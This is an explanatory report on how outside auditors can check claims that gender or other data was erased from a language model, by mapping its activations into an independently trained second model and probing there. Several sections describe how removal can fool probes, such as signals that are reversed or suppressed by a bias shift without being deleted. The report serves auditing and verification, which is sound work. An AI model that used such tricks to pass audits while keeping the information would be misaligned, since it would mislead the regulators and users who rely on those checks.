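# Checking concept erasure in one model with an independently trained second model

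## What is being checked, and why use a second model

Concept erasure and machine unlearning are techniques for removing something from an AI model after training, such as a personal attribute that should not influence decisions, one person's data, a copyrighted book, or knowledge that helps in building weapons. An outsider can test a claim that the removal worked by questioning the model and, with enough access, by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One way to examine those numbers is to translate them into the internal numbers of a second, separately trained model and test whether the concept can still be detected there.

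### Representations, directions and probes

A language model turns a text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of activations, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the model's representation of the text at that layer. We can treat its numbers as coordinates, so that each text is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

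A standard test case uses short biographies labelled with the subject's profession and (binary) gender. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) ran such biographies through BERT, an older text model from Google, and kept one vector per biography from the last layer. It then edited the vectors to remove gender while leaving profession readable. Suppose a company does the same to its own text model and announces that it has removed gender. This report calls the edited model the audited model, and the model before the edit the original model.

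Properties of a text often vary along a line in this space, called a direction. Subtracting the average vector of the men's biographies from the average of the women's gives a rough gender direction. If u is a vector of length one pointing that way, the dot product u·h gives the position along that direction of a biography with representation h. The idea goes back to Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) recounts that they found a gender subspace (one or more such directions taken together) with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

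A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a representation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, w·h + b, and converts it into a probability that the subject is a woman. The investigator fits w and b on some of the biographies and tests the probe on the others. If 60% of the test biographies describe men, always guessing "man" is right 60% of the time, so the probe has found information about gender only if it scores above 60%. Success means that the representation contains the information in a form the probe can use, though the model itself may not use it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent, the probe may be too simple, or there may have been too few training examples.

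### Erasing a concept and unlearning data

In its usual form, concept erasure acts on representations and leaves the weights alone. An eraser is a function r that takes h and hands the rest of the model an edited vector r(h). The crudest one deletes a single direction:

r(h) = h − (u·h)u

Every biography then has position zero along u. One deletion is rarely enough, because other directions also carry gender. A method called INLP therefore trains a gender classifier, projects out what the classifier relied on, trains another on what is left, and repeats. The word "she" is still in the input, so erasing gender at one layer does not guarantee that it is erased at any other. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

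Unlearning changes a model's weights. A provider that trained the model on data D receives a request to forget some part D_f, and wants the model to behave as if it had seen only the rest. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, separates exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the remaining data, and usually requires that retraining. Approximate unlearning aims only for similar weights or similar behaviour, and takes much less computation. Gradient ascent, a common approximate method, reverses the training objective on D_f to make that text less probable. Another method, RMU, retrains a few layers until the model's internal representations of texts from D_f are all close to one random vector.

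Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) survey unlearning in large language models in *SoK* and sort unlearning methods by their intended effect. Some methods aim to remove knowledge, while others aim only to suppress its expression and accept that the model may still encode it. According to the survey, no theory currently guarantees that gradient ascent removes any knowledge, whatever its designers intended.

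Erasure and unlearning differ in two ways that matter to an auditor. First, gender has no natural forget set, since nearly every text about a person carries it, whereas a deletion request can at least in principle name documents. (Ren and colleagues point out that it is still unsettled whether a user should submit an abstract concept or an actual corpus.) Second, the information comes from different places. Each biography given to the model already indicates gender, and the auditor checks whether the representation still contains it. After a provider unlearns somebody's home address, the auditor checks whether the model can still supply the address from its weights when the prompt leaves it out. The same audit could be used for either, but the test texts would have to be quite different.

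### Who would want an outside check

Data protection authorities have an interest in these checks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce them. An authority that is asked to accept a model as anonymous needs more than the company's assertion. It should look for evidence that nobody can extract personal data from the model by reasonable means and that the model's outputs do not relate to the people in the training data. If an authority finds unlawful processing, it may, if proportionate, order the company to erase the model itself.

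A person who asks for deletion has less power and less information than the organisation that receives the request. In February 2026 the EDPB said that the right to erasure was one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights, and that some organisations respond to requests with inefficient anonymisation instead of deletion. That finding covered records in general, and the position for AI models is less clear. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commentators regard full retraining as the most compliant response, but that the French authority accepts cost as a possible ground for refusing it. The paper adds that there is no standard mechanism for verifying the cheaper approximate methods.

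Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a deletion request entitles the user to evidence, which the usual evaluations do not supply. They propose measuring the average difference between the log-probabilities that the original and the unlearned model assign to a response, which should be large for the deleted data and small for the rest. Only the provider holds both models, so the provider computes this statistic. This is a real limitation because, as Xue and colleagues warn, providers may present verification results selectively. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) instead uses a separate auditor, who decides how many independent tests to run, and treats each inspection as an uncertain hypothesis test.

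A developer has its own reasons to want a check before releasing open weights, which anyone can download. The EDPB allows that a public model may need more testing than one only employees can reach, since an unknown number of people will try an unknown range of methods on it. Anyone who downloads the model can read every activation and retrain every layer, and the developer cannot recall the files. Open weights also make an outside audit easy to arrange, whereas the auditor of a closed model has to persuade or compel the company to hand over activations.

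### Four claims that are easy to run together

The announcement "we erased gender" could mean any of the following:

1. The model's outputs no longer reveal gender.
2. A linear probe cannot read gender from the representations.
3. No reader of any kind can recover gender from the representations.
4. Brief further training does not bring gender back.

The claim that a concept no longer appears in a model's outputs is the easiest to test and the easiest to satisfy. For gender, the tester gives the model a biography without pronouns, asks for the next sentence, and checks it for gendered pronouns. A model would pass if a filter replaced "he" and "she" with "they", or if it had been trained to refuse. Ren and colleagues cite one experiment in which an unlearned model answered questions about the forgotten material incorrectly but could still answer correctly when prompted with only part of the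 same question.

For some purposes, however, it is enough to keep information out of a model's outputs, and the law may come to accept this in some cases. Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) describe a proposed Article 9(5) of the GDPR, which covers sensitive data, such as health or religion, that remain in an AI model despite precautions. The company would have to remove the data or, if removal were disproportionately burdensome, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. This is not yet law. The Council of the EU agreed its position on simplifying the data protection rules only on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). But a regulator applying such a rule would need to know which of the two duties a company claims to have met.

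The claim about linear probes is called linear guardedness. It means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the representation better than a constant guess, as measured by the losses normally used to train such classifiers. This property is useful but gives little assurance about more flexible classifiers. For example, all the women's biographies might sit at 0 along some direction, while half of the men's sit at +1 and half at −1. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression, the usual linear probe, can do no better than a constant guess. A classifier that squares the coordinate first can separate the two groups perfectly.

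How serious this is depends on how networks store concepts. Belrose and colleagues suggest that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary, citing interpretability research that has found it useful to describe networks as encoding features in linear subspaces. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) argues that there is no reason in advance to expect neural networks to encode concepts linearly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) adds that most nonlinear erasers have limited guarantees, so it is unclear whether the attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover".

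If no reader can recover gender from a representation, the representation is statistically independent of gender. No finite set of failed probes can establish that, since the next probe might succeed. Erasing gender also conflicts with preserving profession, because most nurses are women and a representation that preserves "nurse" therefore preserves a hint about gender. Simai and colleagues explicitly assume, for their own guarantee, that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. When it is not independent, perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot both hold. A company that says it has left profession intact and made gender unrecoverable has probably overstated one or the other.

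The claim about retraining concerns the weights, so clean-looking activations are not enough to establish it. For example, if an eraser is added to an otherwise unchanged model, anyone who has the files can delete the eraser and recover the original without any training. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that LoRA cannot erase what the base model's weights hold, because it freezes those weights and trains only small add-on matrices. The claim also needs a numerical definition of "brief", because any capable model will learn about gender from enough labelled text, even if it never had the concept. A relearning test is therefore informative only when the auditor compares learning speeds.

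Reading activations through a second model mainly tests the claims about probes and readers. To learn about outputs or the effects of retraining, an auditor needs to test the outputs or retrain the model.

### The audit in outline

The auditor runs the audited model and the second model on the same set of biographies and records the activations of both. The auditor uses part of this shared set, the anchor data, to fit an alignment map, a function that translates the audited model's representations into the second model's. The auditor also trains a probe to locate gender in the second model, where it has not been erased. The auditor then applies that probe, unchanged, to translated activations from biographies that were not used to fit the map or train the probe. The auditor repeats the procedure on controls, most importantly never-learned models, which were trained without the data that teach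 the concept, and compares the scores.

Let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be the representations of a biography x in the audited model and the second model. The map T should make T(h_A(x)) close to h_B(x) across the anchor data. The gender probe g is trained on h_B, and the audit applies it to a new biography x by computing g(T(h_A(x))).

The second model has to be independently trained, meaning that its developer started from fresh random weights and did not copy or imitate the audited model. The training data may overlap. The two models' coordinates don't correspond, so the 200th number in one is unrelated to the 200th number in the other. But separately trained models often arrange concepts similarly, presumably because both are trained to predict the same language about the same world. If both models place biographies of surgeons near those of physicians and far from those of rappers, something like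 a rotation may map one arrangement onto the other. That mapping should then place gender roughly where the second model represents it. This is useful to an outsider because the definition of "gender" comes from a model that the company did not build or tune, and that its eraser could not have been tailored to.

The second model encodes gender itself, and the auditor fits the map to imitate that model's activations, so a positive result might come from the second model or the map rather than the audited model. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, rules out part of this concern. Once the map is fixed, its only input is the audited model's vector, and no function of a vector can contain more information about gender than the vector does. If the audited model's representations of new biographies were independent of gender, their translations would be too.

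The map can exaggerate weak evidence of gender. Suppose the eraser has removed everything about gender except what a person's profession implies. Most nurses in the anchor data are women, so a map that minimises its average error will put nurses on the women's side of the second model's gender direction. The probe will then classify nurses as women, usually correctly, and the auditor may report a failed erasure when only the profession remains, which the company meant to keep. A poorly fitted map can also lose a faint trace of gender, and the auditor then passes a model that still contains it. Before trusting a low score, the auditor would want to check that the same procedure finds gender in the original model, if the company is willing to provide it.

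## Stating exactly what the erasure should guarantee

An auditor cannot test the claim "we erased gender" until the company says which layer it edited, what kind of text the claim covers, which classifiers should be unable to predict gender, and what score counts as failure. Linear guardedness specifies the last two by requiring that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess.

### Guardedness means equal averages

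Let h be the representation of a biography and z its label, +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. A linear reader computes a score w·h + b, and a loss function measures how badly the score fits the label. Belrose and colleagues define linear guardedness over all losses that are convex in the score, meaning that the loss at the average of two scores never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression are both convex. The representation linearly guards gender if, for every convex loss, no choice of w and b achieves a lower average loss than the best constant score.

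They prove that this happens exactly when the average representation of the women's biographies, μ₊, equals that of the men's, μ₋. To see why equal averages are enough, suppose we take any linear reader and replace each woman's score with the women's average score, and each man's with the men's average. The average loss does not go up, because the loss is convex. Since the reader is linear, a group's average score is the reader's score for the group's average representation. So if μ₊ = μ₋, everyone now has the same score, and this constant guess does at least as well as the reader.

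Conversely, if the averages μ₊ and μ₋ differ, a logistic regression can beat the best constant guess. Suppose the regression starts at that guess, and let p be the proportion of women. A small step in the weights w changes the loss at the rate −p(1 − p) w·(μ₊ − μ₋), so a small step in the direction of μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss.

The two class averages are equal exactly when the covariance between representation and label is zero, because Cov(h, z) = 2p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋). If the concept has more than two values, every class must have the same average. Guardedness is therefore easy to check, since the auditor only has to compute averages and subtract. The averages will not match exactly on a finite set of new biographies, so the company's claim also needs a tolerance.

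### An example with correlated directions

Suppose that half the biographies describe women and that two coordinates of the representation carry gender:

x1 = z + noise
x2 = 0.8z + noise

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance one. The best linear reader computes x1 + 0.8x2. This sum averages +1.64 for women and −1.64 for men, with a standard deviation of 1.28, so its sign gives the right answer about 90% of the time.

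Deleting x1, the better indicator of gender, leaves x2, which still predicts gender correctly about 79% of the time. It is better to delete the direction between the class averages, (1, 0.8). This leaves only the combination x2 − 0.8x1, in which the gender terms cancel, so the best reader's accuracy falls to 50%. One deletion is enough here even though two coordinates correlate with gender.

We can now add a coordinate x3 that averages zero for both women and men but has a standard deviation of 1 for women and 2 for men. Its covariance with gender is zero, so it does not affect linear guardedness, and a logistic regression on x3 gives every biography a probability of 50%. A reader that squares x3 can answer "man" whenever x3 is more than about 1.36 from zero, which is right about 66% of the time.

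Even a linear reader can still beat chance. The rule "man if x3 is above 1.36" is linear, and it is right about 58% of the time. The theorem does not exclude this rule because it covers only convex losses, and the number of wrong answers is not a convex loss. "Linear readers stay at chance" is therefore true of probes trained in the usual ways, but not of probes whose cut-off is chosen for the highest accuracy. The claim should name the training method as well as the type of probe.

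### The LEACE formula

Many erasers make the class averages equal. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, is the one that changes the representations least:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h])

From right to left:

- h − E[h] is the biography's representation minus the average over all biographies.
- W is a whitening matrix, the (pseudo)inverse of the square root of the covariance matrix Σ of h. It rescales the space so that every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate.
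- P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label. For a binary concept there is only one.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening.

The result is the part of h that covaries with gender, and the formula subtracts it. For a binary concept and an invertible Σ, some algebra gives a version that is easier to interpret. With δ = μ₊ − μ₋,

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − E[h])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Erasure moves every biography parallel to the line joining the two class averages. The distance depends on the biography's score under the best least-squares predictor of gender, whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. In the two-coordinate example, a biography at (2, 0.5) moves to about (0.54, −0.67).

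Whitening matters when some coordinates are noisier than others. If the noise in x2 had variance four, LEACE would estimate gender from x1 + 0.2x2, giving the noisier coordinate less weight. LEACE and an ordinary perpendicular deletion of the same direction would both make the averages equal, but the average squared distance moved would be about 3.1 with LEACE and 3.8 with the perpendicular deletion.

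On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised it again to 0.158. A company that erases gender to treat men and women equally should therefore not take guardedness as evidence that it has done so.

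The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers linear readers only. Even the probabilities that a linear profession classifier produces can leak gender to a second classifier, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear.
- It covers the texts on which the company computed the averages. Biographies with equal averages tell us little about cover letters.
- It covers the edited layer. Later layers process the edited vectors nonlinearly and can turn a difference in spread, like the one in x3, into a difference in averages. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the eraser for each layer on activations that already include the earlier edits.

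Equal averages do stay equal under any linear map, which restricts what a linear translation into a second model could reveal.

### Why a count of directions does not measure redundancy

INLP, the older method, trains a classifier, projects out its direction and repeats, often for many rounds. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove parts of speech from BERT. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions. So a concept that takes INLP forty rounds to remove isn't necessarily stored in forty places.

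Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that this is a mistake. In the two-coordinate example with equal noise, the classifier's weights are proportional to (1, 0.8), which is also the direction between the class averages, so INLP deletes it and stops after one round. If x2 is recorded in units half as large, its values double but the representation holds the same information. The classifier now uses x1 + 0.4x2, while the class averages differ along (1, 1.6). After INLP deletes the classifier's direction, a reader is still right 72% of the time, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes everything that was left.

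Their own construction has two independent normal variables, S and N. The label is the sign of S, and the representation is (S + aN, N). For any value of a, removing a single direction can make the representation independent of the label, but the iterative procedure stops after one round only if a = 0 and takes two rounds otherwise. In an eight-dimensional version where removing two directions is sufficient, the procedure took two rounds in ordinary coordinates and eight under each of 50 random changes of coordinates, at each of four degrees of distortion. In simulations with a realistic stopping rule, however, the procedure still stopped after one round under a mild distortion (a = 0.25).

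The paper shows that the number of rounds INLP takes becomes stable if the procedure measures angles with a metric that changes along with the coordinates, such as the covariance matrix. The usual version of INLP doesn't use such a metric. Two independently trained models have unrelated coordinates, so if the usual version takes forty rounds in one and twelve in the other, an auditor cannot conclude that the first stores gender more redundantly.

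Jin and colleagues also warn against testing LEACE with a logistic probe trained on the same biographies that the company used to fit the eraser. The eraser makes the class averages in that sample equal, so the probe learns nothing from training and scores exactly at chance on any test set. The auditor therefore needs three separate sets of biographies for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing the probe.

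### Erasing what nonlinear readers can find

A coordinate like x3 calls for an eraser that looks beyond averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of women's representations match that of men's. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of directions and deletes the rest. It picks the directions that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

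MMD² = avg k(a, a′) + avg k(b, b′) − 2 avg k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are representations of two women after the deletion, b and b′ are those of two men, and k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) measures similarity. If people are on average more similar to members of their own group than to members of the other, the MMD is positive. With this choice of k, it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so LEOPARD's objective favors deleting x3. A strong linear signal interferes with the search, and the method usually works better when LEACE is applied first.

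They tested it on about 400,000 biographies, using BERT representations and a small neural network as the classifier. Before erasure, the network identified gender with 99.4% accuracy. When they applied LEACE first and kept 50 directions, accuracy on gender fell to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender, but accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 directions gave 55.9% on gender and 65.5% on profession. On a set of tweets that uses dialect as a label for race, accuracy on the label fell from 88.0% to 57.2%. Two older nonlinear erasers lowered it to 53.7% and preserved more information about the tweets' sentiment.

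*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) removes a nonlinear signal by editing each representation individually, which is less blunt than deleting whole directions. It trains a small neural network to predict the concept and finds the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest. It then keeps only the part of that direction along which similar, unedited representations vary, and takes a limited step. It repeats this many times, with a new network every eight rounds, after which the concept should be hard to find while the representations still look like ones the model would produce. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the two classes differ most in spread.

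The language tests covered 13 models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each concept was paired with something to preserve, such as profession for gender. When the loss on the preserved attribute was limited to one percentage point, a newly trained neural probe beat the majority guess by an average of 18.3 points after LEACE, 14.1 after INLP and 1.6 after MANCE++. With a three-point limit, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 cases and came within half a point of chance in 32 of them. Gender was the hardest concept because of its link to profession. For gender, MANCE++ reached chance on 3 of the 13 models with a one-point limit and on 12 with a five-point limit.

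These are good results, but they come from a single type of probe, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, and the paper describes them as measurements, not guarantees. The paper also appears to choose the best stopping point using the same held-out texts it uses for the reported scores, which would make every iterative method in the comparison look better than it is.

A general guarantee may be impossible. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying much other information, unless the eraser's designer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation holds the concept in encrypted form, so that no feasible probe would find it but anyone with the key could read it.

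### How much can survive perfect erasure

If we ignore the practical difficulties, information theory gives an exact limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calls erasure perfect if the edited representation has zero mutual information with the concept, I(r(h); z) = 0. The edited representation can then retain at most this much information about the original:

I(r(h); h) ≤ H(h | z)

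The right-hand side is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once we know the person's gender. The bound holds because the eraser takes only h as input, so I(r(h); h) = I(r(h); z) + I(r(h); h | z). The first term is zero by assumption, and the second cannot exceed H(h | z).

Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two belonging to women and two to men, so identifying one takes two bits. An eraser can merge each woman's representation with one of the men's. This reaches the limit by keeping one bit, which identifies the pair but reveals nothing about gender. The paper's eraser reaches the limit when the women's representations have the same probabilities as the men's, in any order. If the women's two representations have probabilities of 50% and 50% and the men's have 90% and 10%, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser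 has to randomise and loses more information.

Under this limit, erasing a balanced binary concept need remove only one bit of information, but the limit rests on strong assumptions. The representations must come from a finite set, no representation may belong to both a man and a woman, and the eraser must know all the probabilities. Real activations are continuous, so the probabilities have to be estimated from samples, and the guarantee depends on those estimates.

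Mutual information also doesn't measure meaning. When all representations are equally likely, any pairing reaches the limit, including one that merges a female surgeon with a male rapper. That result would not be perfect for a company that wants to keep profession, because the merge removes the difference between surgeon and rapper.

### When the concept is tied to something worth keeping

Erasing gender conflicts more with preserving profession when the two are more closely linked. Suppose half the biographies describe nurses, 80% of whom are women, and half describe surgeons, 80% of whom are men. A reader who knows only the profession can then guess gender with 80% accuracy.

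A company that wants to keep information about profession can promise that, among people of the same profession, the representation contains no information about gender. That is, I(r(h); z | y) = 0, where y is the profession. The linear version requires women and men to have the same average representation within each profession. The auditor would compare the reader's score with the 80% achievable from profession alone. This conditional guarantee is weaker than LEACE's in one respect, since it lets the overall averages differ, but it may be closer to what the company means.

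Linear guardedness itself conflicts with perfect preservation. If some weighted sum of the edited coordinates equalled 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon, it would covary with gender, which guardedness rules out. The eraser therefore has to remove some of the linear information about profession.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method that limits this damage. SPLICE edits the representations with a projection matrix M that makes their covariance with the concept zero (MΣ_hz = 0) and leaves their covariance with the task label unchanged (MΣ_hy = Σ_hy). Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, it uses the one that moves the representations least. Such a matrix exists as long as the directions that covary with the concept do not overlap with those that covary with the task label.

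One experiment aimed to remove gender stereotypes from Llama models while keeping facts about gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, one extra unit on a scale of male stereotype originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. After LEACE the factor was 0.85, and after SPLICE it was 0.79, so both methods removed most of the effect. The corresponding factor for factual gender was 15.71 originally, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, these figures were 19.02, 7.68 and 13.43 respectively. SPLICE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE did, but it exaggerated the signal in Llama 2 and weakened it in Llama 3, which shows that a method can preserve a covariance exactly and still change the model's behaviour.

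They also prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one. LEACE and SPLICE delete the same directions, so an auditor who fits such a classifier cannot tell which of them the company used, even though the model's own later layers, which nobody has retrained, respond differently.

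### What a new probe finds after a removal aimed at a probe

Some removal methods target a probe, so the same kind of probe is a poor test of the result. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) studied this with memorised text. They paired passages a language model can recite, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, with paraphrases it cannot. They trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart and tested it on a pair left out of training, so that it could not succeed by recognising particular words.

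On the small open model Pythia-70M, the probe's accuracy, averaged over the layers, was 0.32 higher than in a control test between two sets of paraphrases. An untrained copy of the network showed a difference of 0.19, so more than half of the trained model's difference may be unrelated to memory.

Their removal method trains the model with an extra penalty at several layers:

(w·(h_memorised − h_paraphrase))²

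Here w is the probe's current direction, which they refit every 25 steps. The penalty pulls each pair together only along w. When they then trained a new probe at the deepest layer, its accuracy on unseen passages was 0.000. Reversing its answers gives an accuracy of 1.000, but an auditor looking for low scores might record the result as a success.

Rupa and Andy conclude that the training reversed the signal without removing it, and they recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction raises scores even when there is no signal, so they compare the result with scores from shuffled labels. When they took the best layer's score, 5% of the shuffles reached about 0.929 or more.

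A probe can also rank pairs the wrong way round because of how the eraser was fitted. Suppose an eraser has made the average difference over seven pairs exactly zero. The average over any six of them must then point in the opposite direction to the seventh. A simple probe that uses the average difference of six pairs will therefore rank the seventh the wrong way round every time, even if the differences are pure noise. Reversing that probe would not help anyone read a new passage. An auditor should rule out this explanation by testing on passages that were not used in the removal.

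Rupa and Andy had applied the penalty only to the last token of each passage (a token is a word or part of a word). Other classifiers did find a signal when the activations were averaged over all tokens, and the best of the eight kinds tested reached 0.979. After Rupa and Andy extended the penalty to these averages, a new linear probe's score fell to 0.548 at one middle layer, but the best nonlinear classifier there still reached 0.789. In Mistral-7B, a larger model, corrected accuracy at the five targeted layers fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714, and a layer they had not targeted still gave 0.881. The pools of passages are small and the scores from shuffled labels are high, so these figures are better evidence that the choice of classifier matters than of how much memory survives.

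The same work shows that erasing a concept at one layer does not guarantee that it stays erased at later layers or that the model's output changes. Deleting the probe's direction at a middle layer of Pythia-70M reduced the difference in accuracy there from 0.64 to 0.16, but part of the difference returned two layers later, and the model still reproduced the text.

### Features that are suppressed but not deleted

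It is hard to know what a suppressed feature would look like in a large model. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) uses networks small enough to trace one. Each network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs them, so the features have to share directions. In the clearest case, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions along one line. Deleting the line removes B but roughly doubles the average error on A, and LEACE does about the same damage.

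If the two directions differ slightly, a linear edit can remove B and keep A, but it must amplify some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. This minimum is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99.

The researchers froze the layer that compresses the inputs and penalised the network for reporting B. The B output fell almost to zero, and its AUROC (the probability that an input with B scores higher than one without it) was 0.505, or chance. Training had mostly lowered a constant, the bias, so that the output's activation function cut the signal off at zero. Restoring the old bias raised the AUROC to 0.815. The researchers had saved that value before the suppression, and an outside attacker would probably not have it. Still, a test of the outputs would have passed this network even though its representation had not changed.

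When the compressing layer could also change, the result was closer to real deletion. Training only on the other 15 outputs shrank B's contribution to the representation from 0.2 to 0.0025, because B was interfering with them. A linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.508, but a more flexible classifier built from decision trees still scored 0.718. Adding a little random noise to the representation lowered that classifier's score to 0.506, so the remaining information about B was faint and fragile, though brief retraining might amplify it.

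These are toy networks with independent features, and the authors do not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way. But the example shows that an audit's result can depend on the type of reader. On the same networks, an auditor using a linear probe would have reported successful erasure, while one using decision trees would have reported failure.

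## What a second model can add, and which one to choose

Translating the audited model's activations into a second model adds no information about the concept, and a linear translation does not help a linear probe find the information already there. A second model is useful for other reasons, most of which depend on the company not having helped build it.

### Why a translation cannot add information

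Suppose the alignment map is linear, so it multiplies each representation by a matrix A and adds a constant vector t. The covariance between representation and label then changes in a simple way:

Cov(Ah + t, z) = A Cov(h, z)

Belrose and colleagues use this identity to work out which linear edits erase a concept, and it also applies to a translation. If the audited model linearly guards gender, as it does after LEACE, then Cov(h, z) is zero, and so is the right-hand side for every A. The translated biographies of women and men therefore still have equal averages, and a linear probe in the second model can do no better than a constant guess.

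A similar limit holds when the erasure is imperfect. If the second model's probe has weights w and constant b, its score for a translated biography is

w·(Ah + t) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·t + b)

This is a linear probe on the audited model with weights Aᵀw, so it cannot beat the best linear probe on that model for the same labels and texts. An auditor who has plenty of labelled biographies and wants a linear test should therefore train a probe directly on the audited model, even if they also run other tests.

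A nonlinear map can help a linear probe. Take the coordinate x3 from the earlier example, which averages zero for everyone but has a standard deviation of 1 for women and 2 for men. A map that outputs the square of x3 gives averages of 1 and 4, which a linear probe can tell apart. The map has not created information, because the data processing inequality holds for every function T:

I(T(h); z) ≤ I(h; z)

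Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, reconcile these two facts by measuring information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(z | h) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees h, and H_V(z) the lowest it can achieve without seeing h. The usable information is

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

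V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor, and it is zero when V contains only linear classifiers and the representation linearly guards the concept. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when data is processed, for example when someone decrypts a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general, noting that a transformed input can be easier to learn from without containing any new information.

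If a nonlinear translation reveals gender in new biographies, the audited model contained that information. But the auditor could have applied the same nonlinear function to the audited model without a second model. The second model's practical value therefore depends on whether the auditor would have found that function on their own.

### What the second model supplies instead

The second model can supply a definition of the concept that the company did not choose. If the company labelled biographies by their pronouns, it has made the averages equal only for those labels and texts. A second model might also group texts by first names, women's colleges or sports teams, which the audited model might still encode in a cover letter with no pronouns. The second model's direction may not be a better definition of gender, and the auditor still has to choose the examples that train the probe.

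A second model also lets the auditor search the audited model without labelled examples from it. Fitting the map requires only pairs of activations for the same texts, not gender labels. The auditor trains the probe once in the second model, and the map turns its weights w into the weights Aᵀw for the audited model. This helps when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled biographies and 4,096 coordinates, a probe trained from scratch can usually fit the labels perfectly even if they are random. But 100 biographies are enough to measure the accuracy of one direction chosen in advance, with a standard error of about five percentage points. A translated probe can therefore beat a directly trained one, though it cannot beat the best possible one.

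In stitching, the auditor feeds the translated activations into the second model's later layers and examines the output. These layers are nonlinear and have already been trained on far more text than an auditor could label, so they may use patterns that a small probe would miss. But they may also fail on edited activations unlike any they processed in training, so they won't necessarily extract more information than a good nonlinear probe would.

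Finally, the second model gives the auditor a common standard for comparing probe scores. A score of 60% means little on its own. If the auditor translates representations from the original model, the audited model and a model that never learned the concept into the second model's space, and applies the same probe to each, the three scores are easier to compare, although the quality of each translation still affects them.

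### A false alarm with nothing left to find

The audited model's activations can predict the second model's gender score well even when no gender information survives in them.

Suppose the second model's probe gives each biography the score

s = z + c

where z is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and c is some other property of the text, such as how warmly it is written. Half the biographies describe women, so z has variance one. Let c be normally distributed with variance one and independent of z. This is a reasonable gender probe, since the sign of s is right about 84% of the time.

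Now suppose the eraser has removed z completely and left c intact. The best prediction of s from the audited model is simply c, and the proportion of variance it explains is

R² = Var(c) / Var(z + c) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The auditor wrongly concludes that the erasure failed because the audited model predicts half the variance in the second model's gender score, a correlation of 0.71. The translated score is just c, which averages zero for both women and men, and its sign matches the person's gender 50% of the time. If c had variance three, R² would rise to 0.75, even though the audited model would still contain nothing about gender.

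The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing the translated scores with the gender labels instead of with the second model's scores. A model that never learned the concept but encodes warmth would also give an R² of 0.5, which would be another sign that the result is unrelated to the erasure.

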